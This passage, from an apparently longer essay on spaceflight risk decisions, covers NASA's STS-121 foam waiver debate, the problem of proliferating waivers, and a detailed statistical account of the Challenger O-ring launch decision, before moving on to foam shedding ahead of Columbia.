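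A larger dispute about the same mission was over foam. Columbia broke up in 2003 because a 1.67-pound piece of foam from the external tank had made a hole in its wing. Another large piece came off on the next mission, in 2005, and NASA removed the foam ramps it had come from. That left 37 smaller "ice-frost ramps" covering metal brackets on the tank. Engineers tried a new design for these, but it failed in a wind tunnel.

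The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers classified this risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected it to happen at some point in about 100 flights. STS-121 became the first Shuttle mission to fly with a risk formally classed as unacceptable.

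Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that about 20 senior officials voted at the Flight Readiness Review in June. Chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted "no-go". NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that shared their concern and thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

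Both officials wrote by hand on the readiness certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to proceeding, because they saw a threat to the vehicle but not to the crew. Foam damage would not prevent the Shuttle from reaching orbit. If the crew could not repair it, they could shelter on the International Space Station until another Shuttle or Russian Soyuz capsules brought them home. O'Connor added that the risk was only "barely" unacceptable, and that he had voted "no-go" so that the decision would go to the highest level.

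That level was NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin. He disagreed with the classification and argued that NASA had to accept some risk to the programme to finish the station before the Shuttle retired in 2010. He said he would not want to continue flying the Shuttle if NASA had another major launch accident. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely thirteen days later.

The distinction between crew and vehicle was reasonable, but the rescue plan had a serious weakness. The rescue Shuttle's tank would have had the same ramps, because NASA would have had no time to change them. O'Connor acknowledged that launching it would be a difficult decision. The engineers hoped to show that any damage to Discovery was within what they had already predicted, but NASA would have had to argue this just after its optimistic assumption had failed.

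It is also unclear how much the review could have changed the decision. According to SpaceNews, Griffin had announced in April that the mission would fly with the existing ramps. The two votes still mattered because they made him accept the risk formally and in front of the people who objected.

NASA faced a similar choice before Artemis II. The heat shield on the uncrewed Artemis I capsule had cracked in more than 100 places, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* (2026). NASA kept the design and changed the re-entry path. Griffin's argument did not apply, because a crew returning from the Moon has no station to shelter in.

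### What a safe landing shows

| Case | What people knew | Who decided | Time to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn's retrorocket pack, 1962 | One signal of a loose heat shield, possibly false | Kraft and Williams | About three hours | Safe landing; the signal was false |
| Upper winds, 1988 | Winds outside the old limit, and a new estimate of wing strength | Mission managers, all in agreement | Overnight | Launch once the winds met the new limit; safe landing |
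| Fuel sensors, 2006 | Earlier faults with no confirmed cause | Shuttle programme | Weeks | A contingency plan for STS-121, which landed safely |
| Foam on STS-121, 2006 | A risk formally classed as unacceptable | Griffin | Months | Safe landing |

All these flights ended safely, but that is weak evidence about whether the decisions were sound. Suppose "probable" in the foam classification meant a 50 percent chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights. The risk would then be about one in 145 on each flight, and about 11 percent over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned. Even if the engineers were right, more than 99 percent of flights would end safely.

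Suppose someone else puts the risk at one in 1,000. Both that person and the engineers expect a safe landing, so a single safe landing lowers the odds favouring the engineers' estimate over the other by only about 0.6 percent. Halving those odds would take about 117 safe flights in a row.

NASA had used the same weak evidence in the 1980s, when it told the National Research Council that no waiver of a launch commit criterion had ever caused a problem. It averaged two waivers per launch, so it had granted about 50 by the time of the Challenger accident. If each had carried a 3 percent chance of disaster, there would have been about a one in five chance of all 50 passing without one.

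### From over 5,000 waivers to under 500

Most of the Shuttle's waivers covered parts of its design rather than a particular countdown. NASA's policy prohibited flying with certain critical items, such as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Since nobody could build a Shuttle without such parts, NASA waived the policy for each one and recorded why it was keeping the part.

The National Research Council found in 1988 that these explanations seemed biased towards proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant contrary evidence. It found no detailed independent assessment of them. NASA formally treated all the most critical items alike, although some failures were far more likely than others. The council warned that this took senior managers' attention away from the worst dangers.

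The programme had more than 5,000 active waivers by the time of the Columbia accident and, according to Hale, fewer than 500 by June 2005. Many of the old waivers covered equipment that NASA had since redesigned or stopped flying, and a few duplicated other paperwork. Hale also found that too many waivers lasted for the life of the programme, with no plan to meet the requirement again, and that too many had been justified only by the schedule, with no estimate of the risk.

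When there are many waivers, the important ones are hard to find because reading takes time. At ten minutes each, a manager would need about 20 working weeks to read 5,000 waivers and about two weeks to read 500. If ten of the waivers were dangerous, they would make up one in 500 of the larger pile and one in 50 of the smaller. People who see hundreds of harmless waivers in a row also come to expect the next one to be harmless.

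Much of the cut in waivers was bookkeeping, so it did not make the Shuttle ten times safer. A high count also does not prove that an organisation is careless. Hale argued that the Shuttle had more waivers because its requirements were stricter, and he was at least partly right, since a programme with vague requirements would need hardly any.

### Rigid rules and easy waivers

Rule writers cannot foresee every situation in which a rule will apply. If Glenn's controllers had followed the normal procedure and the signal had been real, he would have died. Limits can also be based on old or crude calculations, as with the hydrogen limit that Artemis inherited from the Shuttle. NASA officials similarly told the National Research Council that two waivers were a tiny share of the about 2,000 criteria that applied to each launch, and that engineers usually knew of extra margin discovered since they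 set the limit.

The council was not persuaded, and many of its members felt that a criterion people can waive is not a valid criterion. If engineers know a limit is too strict, they can correct it before the countdown. If they waive it each time instead, the launch team learns that violations are negotiable. The limit is then least likely to stop a launch when everyone wants to go ahead, even though that is when the team most needs it.

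The council recommended that most of the criteria be impossible to waive. A short separate list would give the exceptions, the circumstances that justified a waiver, and the person who could grant it. Launch directors objected to rules that could never be broken, and the council replied that the best launch director is one who can live with a conservative system.

This is a good design, but prohibiting waivers for most of 2,000 criteria would work only if NASA first made the limits much more accurate. A smaller core of absolute limits seems more practical. The weather rules that NASA later made unwaivable show that a launch programme can operate with some absolute limits.

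The council also distinguished overriding a rule to launch from overriding one to stop. It wrote that launch commit criteria "should not be allowed to force a launch", and cited the Atlas-Centaur that NASA lost to lightning in 1987. Stopping should need less justification, at least before liftoff, because a mistaken stop usually only delays the launch.

Complying with every rule still leaves room for judgement. Hale (2004), in *Letter to the NASA Space Shuttle Team From Wayne Hale on Risk*, recalls giving the "go" for a Shuttle to return from orbit 28 times without ever being completely certain. When forecasters predicted acceptable landing weather, they were wrong about 3 percent of the time. But Hale adopts a retired NASA official's distinction between accepting a risk and "gambling", which is skipping the tests or analysis that would show how large the risk is.

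### Tests for a sound waiver

A waiver should rest on new evidence about the danger. The 1988 wind waiver did, because engineers had learned something about the strength of the wing. A tight schedule is a reason to look for such evidence, but it doesn't justify a waiver by itself. STS-121 is a harder case because, although models of the foam had improved and O'Connor said that concern was falling, Griffin's decision depended more on how he valued the vehicle, the crew and the station.

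Someone who does not answer to the programme manager should check that evidence. The fuel sensor dispute shows the benefit, since a second group of engineers identified the common-cause problem and saw that a second attempt would be a weak test. The reviewer needs time to examine the calculation, so if the analysis is done overnight, the reviewer should already know the system.

The rationale should be in writing and state when the waiver stops applying. The fuel sensor waiver did this well by listing the failures that would still stop the launch. A written rationale also lets people judge the decision later by what its makers knew at the time, which matters because a safe landing is weak evidence that the decision was sound. In an emergency like Glenn's, the rationale may have to be written after the crew is home.

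Every waiver also needs an expiry date. Without one, people can forget why they made the exception and treat it as the normal rule, as happened with many of the Shuttle's 5,000 waivers. If a waiver expires after one flight, someone has to justify it again, taking into account anything learned from that flight.

Finally, the person accountable for the whole flight should know about the waiver and any objections to it. O'Connor and Scolese made sure of this in 2006. Twenty years earlier, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had found that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass key Shuttle managers. One example was a launch constraint on the booster seals that had been waived for six flights in a row.

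## The Challenger launch decision

The constraint that NASA waived for six flights in a row concerned rubber seals in the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. When Challenger lifted off on mission 51-L at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986, cameras at the pad recorded a puff of smoke beside a joint in its right booster, where the seals had failed. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

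The boosters had no temperature limit when Challenger launched, though many people remember the accident as managers overriding one. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, proposed a limit the night before the launch, and NASA's managers argued against adopting it.

### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster's motor had four steel cases full of solid propellant, which workers stacked at Kennedy Space Center. The rim of one case, called the tang, fit into a U-shaped groove, called the clevis, on the rim of the next. Engineers called these connections field joints because workers assembled them at the launch site rather than at Thiokol's factory in Utah. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in. A layer of putty shielded them from the heat.

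The O-rings needed gas pressure to seal. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty towards the primary O-ring, compress the air in between and force the ring into the gap between the tang and clevis. This had to happen in a fraction of a second, while the pressure was also bending the steel. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

In 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure and found that the steel bent the wrong way, moving the tang and clevis apart and opening the gap at the primary ring by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A memo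 he drafted in January 1979 warned that the secondary ring could come away from its sealing surface completely, but investigators never found a reply to it.

In November 1980, NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup, the secondary ring. NASA wrote in the same entry that nobody knew whether this ring would seal once the motor had reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup beyond that point, and on 17 December 1982 they removed the "R", which officially made the joint a single failure point. NASA required a backup for systems this critical, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next flight.

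Removing the "R" changed few minds. Several Marshall managers told the Commission that they still thought the joint had a working backup unless its parts fit unusually badly. Some Marshall and Thiokol documents continued to list the joint as 1R.

### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. More damage followed in February 1984, and Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held pressure. That margin of about 5 percent became the justification for continuing to fly, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

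Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, attacked this reasoning in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Officials had argued that the joint had a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. Feynman compared the joint to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

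The procedure for checking the seals made the erosion worse. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks, but the putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas onto the ring. The Commission found damage to the joint between the motor and its nozzle on 12 percent of flights at the original pressure of 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal.

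Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch yet, with the O-rings at an estimated 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight could have the same problem, but called the condition "acceptable". Two weeks later, at the top-level readiness review, Thiokol's 18-page analysis had shrunk to one chart with no mention of temperature.

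Thiokol also tested how well a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol thought the secondary ring in a real booster could be trusted for only the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

### The launch constraint of July 1985

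In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary O-ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed.

Under a 1980 Marshall rule, such a constraint stayed in place until engineers solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy interpreted the rule more loosely, telling the Commission that his team had to address the problem at each readiness review and check that the damage was still within its test experience. He had the authority to lift the constraint himself and lifted it for flights 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C.

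This constraint covered the nozzle joint, but Marshall's report on the field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger, listed none. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why, since if the erosion analysis had failed for one joint, the analysis for the other should at least be suspect. Mulloy answered that the 51-B ring had probably been faulty from the start, and that a leak check at 100 pounds had missed it. The field joints were already getting the 200-pound check. This plausibly explained one bad ring, but it let NASA keep an erosion model that had just been wrong by a factor of almost two.

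NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston, Arnold Aldrich. Neither Aldrich nor his superior Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, knew of this constraint. The Commission found no mention of it in any readiness review briefing.

On 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol managers briefed Headquarters on every known case of seal erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem and recommended an "accelerated pace" of work on the seals. They also concluded that the Shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime if the joints passed their leak checks and other inspections.

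Some of Thiokol's engineers were much more worried. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, had written to the company's vice president of engineering on 31 July that a field joint failure could cause "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October, Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a progress report with "HELP!" He had come to think the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had told anyone, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

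In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. Asked why he had drafted the request, Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but the staff who ran the system mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. The launch constraint therefore never came up in the final reviews for Challenger, which flew with no record of a waiver.

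### 27 January: from a scrub to a teleconference

NASA scrubbed a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of crosswinds at the runway the Shuttle would need in an emergency. Managers then asked everyone whether they could try again at 9:38 the next morning, and nobody reported a problem with the boosters. At 2 p.m. the mission management team heard that the temperature would be in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about eleven hours. The team discussed frozen drains and water pipes on the pad, and its leaders told members to call if anything else came up.

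A Marshall manager had meanwhile asked Thiokol whether the cold worried the company. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time, and they were "very adamant" that it did. He phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who obtained the latest forecast, a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at launch. McDonald wanted this to be an engineering decision, not a management one, so he told Ebeling to have the engineers recommend a minimum temperature and to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering.

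Two Marshall managers understood Thiokol differently as early as the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle projects, heard a recommendation to delay, while his boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed an answer. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz told the Commission that he himself decided not to.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold made the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the delay was long enough, the joint would already have opened too far for the secondary ring to take over. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

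Thiokol's 53°F threshold was hard to defend. The company had no evidence that the seals worked at 53°F and failed at 50°F. It had picked the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown, and that flight had produced the worst soot leak. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

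Mulloy had data suggesting that the O-rings could seal in the cold. An O-ring had sealed in two tests with cold gas at 30°F, and a test motor had fired successfully at 40°F. But the gas tests did not use an actual joint, and technicians had smoothed the putty by hand before firing test motors, which they could not do on the pad. The gas tests checked whether pressure would seat a cold ring before the joint moved, while Thiokol's spring-back test checked whether a cold ring could follow the metal as the joint opened. In flight, both could matter within the same half second.

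Mulloy also objected to setting a new limit. He later said that there was no launch commit criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol wanted to create one on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without it. He said that with a minimum of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April. Witnesses remembered blunter wording, and Mulloy could not recall exactly when he had said it.

He had a point about procedure, since nobody could properly review or rehearse a criterion written overnight. But his fear about April was exaggerated. The proposed limit of 53°F was the coldest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown, so it would have allowed all 24 earlier launches, including one in January 1985 and another on 12 January 1986. A temporary hold would also have been enough, without settling a permanent rule that night.

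George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reading of the data but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch, given what his engineers had said. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

### The caucus

The break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers.

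Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision among themselves. Mason and Lund remembered the discussion as calm and rational. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the break.

The executives argued mainly that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring was in position and would. The second argument relied on the secondary ring, which NASA had stopped counting as a backup three years earlier. The executives could still defend that argument for the first instants after ignition, when the joint had barely moved. But Boisjoly's whole argument was that, in the cold, those instants would pass before a ring had sealed.

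Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversal in the burden of proof. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its motors were ready to fly, but that night, Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The evidence was too uncertain for Thiokol to prove that the seal would fail or for NASA to prove that it would hold, and when evidence is that uncertain, the side with the burden of proof loses.

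The call resumed at about 11 p.m., and Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that no one had asked for his view of the final recommendation, and he saw no point in saying more. Hardy and William Lucas, Marshall's director, both said after the accident that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were against it. That was easy to say in hindsight, but a poll of the engineers by name would have taken only a few minutes.

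McDonald kept arguing in person at Kennedy. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had launched a motor outside the conditions it was qualified for. He gave three reasons to wait: the seals, ice on the pad, and rough seas that were driving away the ships meant to recover the boosters. The managers told him they would pass on his concerns as advice.

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice, but not the seals. Mulloy thought the seal question was a matter for the booster project and had already been resolved. At 5 a.m. he told Lucas about the seal question. Lucas, who was not in the launch decision chain, did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

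### Rockwell's warning about ice

The next argument was about ice on the launch pad. Workers had left the water trickling overnight to keep the pad's pipes from bursting, and it froze all over the service tower, forming icicles up to two feet long. Ice also covered the route to the baskets the crew would have used to escape a fire on the pad. The Commission thought somebody should have told the crew about it.

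Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that flying ice would damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. From California, the head of its Shuttle division, Rocco Petrone, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not consider it safe to launch. But at the mission management team's 9 a.m. meeting, his colleague Robert Glaysher said, by his own account, that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly".

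NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would land well short of the orbiter. Their calculation left out the air that the boosters would suck in at ignition, an effect nobody could predict. Aldrich polled the meeting, and the three NASA managers responsible for the orbiter and the pad recommended launching. Aldrich took Rockwell's answer as a concern, not an objection, because it resembled cautious comments the company had made before, but Glaysher thought he had said no. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, said that the question at a launch conference is simple and that "maybe" is not an answer.

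The ice did not cause the accident, but Aldrich told the Commission that he would not have overruled a "no-go" from Rockwell. Hardy had said much the same about Thiokol the night before the launch. Either contractor could therefore probably have stopped the launch with a clear refusal, but Thiokol withdrew its refusal under questioning and Rockwell never gave one that NASA recognised.

B. K. Davis, a member of the ice inspection team, advised launching as early as possible because sunshine would loosen the ice and make it more likely to fly around. Thiokol had suggested waiting until at least noon so that the seals could warm up. Aldrich knew about Davis's advice but not Thiokol's. He could have launched as late as 12:30 p.m., but Challenger left almost an hour before that. Although the extra hour would hardly have brought the joints to 53°F, the choice shows how one missing fact could distort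 an otherwise careful decision.

The final polls could not correct this because people can report a fault only if they know about it, as the earlier formulas for polls suggest. Launch director Gene Thomas, the director of Kennedy Space Center and the two top Shuttle managers all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objection.

### The limit that did not exist

Between about 7 and 9 a.m., Davis measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and read about 25°F on the left one and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. After correcting the instrument, he later revised the 8°F reading to 19°F and estimated that the seal had warmed to between 28 and 30°F by launch. Thiokol calculated after the accident that the failed joint had been colder, at about 16°F, because heat had flowed through a strut towards the liquid hydrogen tank.

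The ice team did not report these readings. The team compared its readings with written limits, and its leader, Charles Stevenson, told the Commission that the boosters had no redline for surface temperature. Aldrich held a long meeting about the cold that morning but did not learn how cold the boosters were.

The Shuttle did have a general temperature criterion, which Stevenson gave as 31 to 99°F. The launch met it, since the air near the pad was at 36°F at liftoff. Stevenson's testimony also shows why the criterion protected the joints poorly: steel left overnight in freezing air next to a tank of liquid hydrogen can be much colder than the surrounding air the next morning.

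Another temperature, 40°F, came closer to being a limit. McDonald understood that NASA had required the motor to work between 40 and 90°F, and he argued against launching below 40. Mulloy replied that the minimum applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine" because such a large mass of propellant changes temperature so slowly that, he said, the motor could sit in air at 100 below zero for hours and still meet the minimum. If McDonald was right about what the requirement meant, NASA flew outside a written specification. But it was a design requirement, open to two readings, and no one had turned it into a launch commit criterion for the joint.

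The Commission describes only one launch commit criterion as outside its limits that night, an advisory one about the weather where the boosters would come down. Mulloy reported it to Aldrich, who decided to go ahead and risk losing some parachutes and other parts. The Commission's account of the decision does not describe anyone changing or waiving a temperature limit.

NASA's managers followed the formal criterion for a small loss of equipment and discussed it with the right person, but they kept the far more serious question about the seals to themselves, partly because no criterion required them to report it. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if the criteria had included a minimum temperature of 53°F. He might have come under pressure to waive that limit, but he would have known about it.

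### What the flight history could have told them

That night, the managers looked at the flights on which O-rings in the field joints had suffered damage. The Commission later set out the data:

| Flight | O-ring temperature | Damaged field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 51-C | 53°F | 2 |
| 41-B | 57°F | 1 |
| 61-C | 58°F | 1 |
| 41-C | 63°F | 1 |
| STS-2 | 70°F | 1 |
| 41-D | 70°F | 1 |
| 61-A | 75°F | 2 |

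These seven flights alone show no clear pattern. Two damaged joints at 53°F look much like two at 75°F. But the table leaves out the 16 flights on which inspectors found no damage, and all of those took place at 66°F or above. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The boosters of one more flight were lost at sea.)

Anyone with a list of the flights could have estimated how likely this was to be chance. If temperature made no difference, the probability that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

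C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855

or about one in 250. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k flights out of n.

The flight record is good evidence that cold mattered, even allowing for how much easier it is to find patterns after an accident. All four cold flights came after NASA introduced the higher leak-check pressure for the field joints, so the pressure could also explain their damage. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warm ones did. The probability of that by chance is about one in 90.

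In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, using only data from before the accident. They modelled the probability p that a given field joint would suffer damage at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, and obtained

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

At 60°F this gives each joint about a 14 percent probability of damage, so NASA could expect damage to fewer than one of the six field joints on a flight. At 31°F the probability is 82 percent, or about five damaged joints out of six.

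Most damaged joints did not leak, so they also estimated the probability of each further step: gas getting past the primary ring, eroding the secondary ring and causing it to fail. They concluded that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. The vehicle had six joints, so 13 percent for the whole vehicle is a little over 2 percent for each joint.

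The 13 percent figure is uncertain. No Shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F, so the curve extends 22 degrees below the data, and gas had reached a secondary ring only a few times. Yet even a much lower estimate would have justified a delay. Waiting for a 60-degree day would have reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points. Under the earlier rule for holds, the wait was worthwhile unless it cost more than 11 percent of the value of the Shuttle and its crew.

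Feynman found that NASA's managers put the probability of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Solid rockets had historically failed about once in every 25 flights, and he thought better parts and inspection might reduce that to one in 100. A manager who believes the risk is one in 100,000 will need very strong evidence to be convinced that the next day's launch is dangerous.

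Thiokol and Marshall had a year to do this analysis, which it would be unfair to expect Boisjoly to produce in an afternoon. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, but nobody compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones in any of the reviews that followed.

### Three explanations

The Commission, chaired by William Rogers, put most weight on failed communication. The people who made the final decision did not know about the constraint, the history of damage or the objections of Thiokol's engineers. The Commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

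The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own inquiry in 1986 and disagreed. It blamed poor technical decisions over several years by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had known about the problem with the joint and failed to fix it.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, offered a third explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. In her account, engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage over several years, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then officially accepted it as a tolerable risk. Each acceptance became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Every step had data, signatures and a review behind it, so the people involved did not feel they were taking larger and larger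 gambles.

The August 1985 briefing is the best evidence that the failure was not purely one of communication. Headquarters heard the history of erosion in detail, and NASA kept flying. The Commission found that the briefing contained enough information to require corrective action before the next flight. The people at Marshall and Thiokol who knew most about the joint also approved one launch after another. Giving senior officials more information would have helped only if they had interpreted it differently from the specialists who supplied it.

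On the last night, though, communication probably did matter. Thiokol's engineers opposed a launch for the first time, and four officials who might have listened never heard about it. The officials' claims that they would have stopped the launch are hard to test. Still, Aldrich had no reason to favour Marshall's view of the seals, and he spent several hours on an ice problem that turned out to be harmless.

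The House committee's account fits the engineering record well. Marshall's own engineers had asked for a redesign in the 1970s, and the erosion model's failure in 1985 did not lead to a general rethink. But calling the decisions poor does not explain why so many competent people made them. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying "under normal circumstances". McDonald, who argued hard for a delay, had signed the December request to close the O-ring problem. Neither man was careless or ignorant, and Vaughan's account explains their behaviour much better than the committee's does.

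Her claim that people followed the rules needs some qualification. Marshall broke a written requirement by not reporting the launch constraint to Aldrich. Aldrich also testified that the discussions between Marshall and headquarters in the summer of 1985 had bypassed his office, contrary to the programme's documented channels. Gradual acceptance also does not fully explain the teleconference, where Thiokol's engineers rejected the accepted risk and their managers gave way. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much, but Lund's testimony suggests they influenced others.

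Vaughan's explanation is therefore the strongest for the years before January 1986, when NASA came to accept limited erosion in a joint that was designed not to erode. The Commission's is stronger for the final twelve hours before launch. Both help explain why the joint had no redline for temperature. After years of accepting the damage, nobody saw a reason to set one, and without it the ice team had no reason to mention that they had measured 8°F on part of the right booster.

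## Decisions after launch: Columbia and Starliner

A crew in orbit has limited supplies and must eventually come home, so even carrying on with the plan means accepting a risk. NASA faced this problem in January 2003, after foam hit the Shuttle Columbia during launch, and again in the summer of 2024, after thrusters failed on Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Columbia's seven astronauts died during re-entry on 1 February 2003, while Starliner's two astronauts returned safely in a different spacecraft.

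### Foam on earlier flights

The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at -423°F. Without insulation it would have collected thick ice, which could break off and damage the orbiter, so NASA covered the tank in foam. But foam broke off too, sometimes in pieces as large as a briefcase.

The original specification, quoted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), prohibited the Shuttle from shedding any debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. The heat shield therefore had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds. The foam that hit Columbia weighed about 1.67 pounds and struck at roughly 750 feet per second, so its energy was

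½ × (1.67 / 32.2) × 750² ≈ 14,600 foot-pounds

or more than two million times the requirement. The panels on the front of the wing were much stronger than the specification demanded, according to the board's findings as reprinted by Spaceflight Now, but nobody had designed them for a blow like this.

Debris violated the specification on the first flight, in 1981, and workers replaced more than 300 tiles afterward. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles. Because the orbiters kept landing safely, people at NASA began to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights, much as they had come to accept eroded O-rings before Challenger.

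Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam where the orbiter's nose was attached to the tank. The ramp lost foam on at least six flights before Columbia's last:

| Flight | Date | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | Repaired the orbiter and closed the problem |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Made vent holes in the foam to release trapped gas |
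| STS-50 | June 1992 | One office accepted the risk; another said there was no safety issue |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | None; nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | Ordered a study, eventually due after two more flights |

NASA had a procedure that could have stopped the launches after STS-112. If managers classed an event as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA's photo analysts recommended this classification for the foam loss on STS-112, and managers had used it for every earlier loss of ramp foam they knew about. This time they assigned an "action", which didn't hold up a launch or require anyone to discuss the foam at Columbia's readiness review. The review documents don't mention the foam.

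The readiness review for the flight in between, STS-113, discussed the foam. The manager of the tank project argued that foam had never been a safety problem and said, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from the same area at 99 percent. It counted only the flights since the last loss it knew of, and it treated both ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although no one had ever seen the right one do so. The 99 percent figure probably came from counting one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which gives a loss rate of about 0.8 percent. The board counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent.

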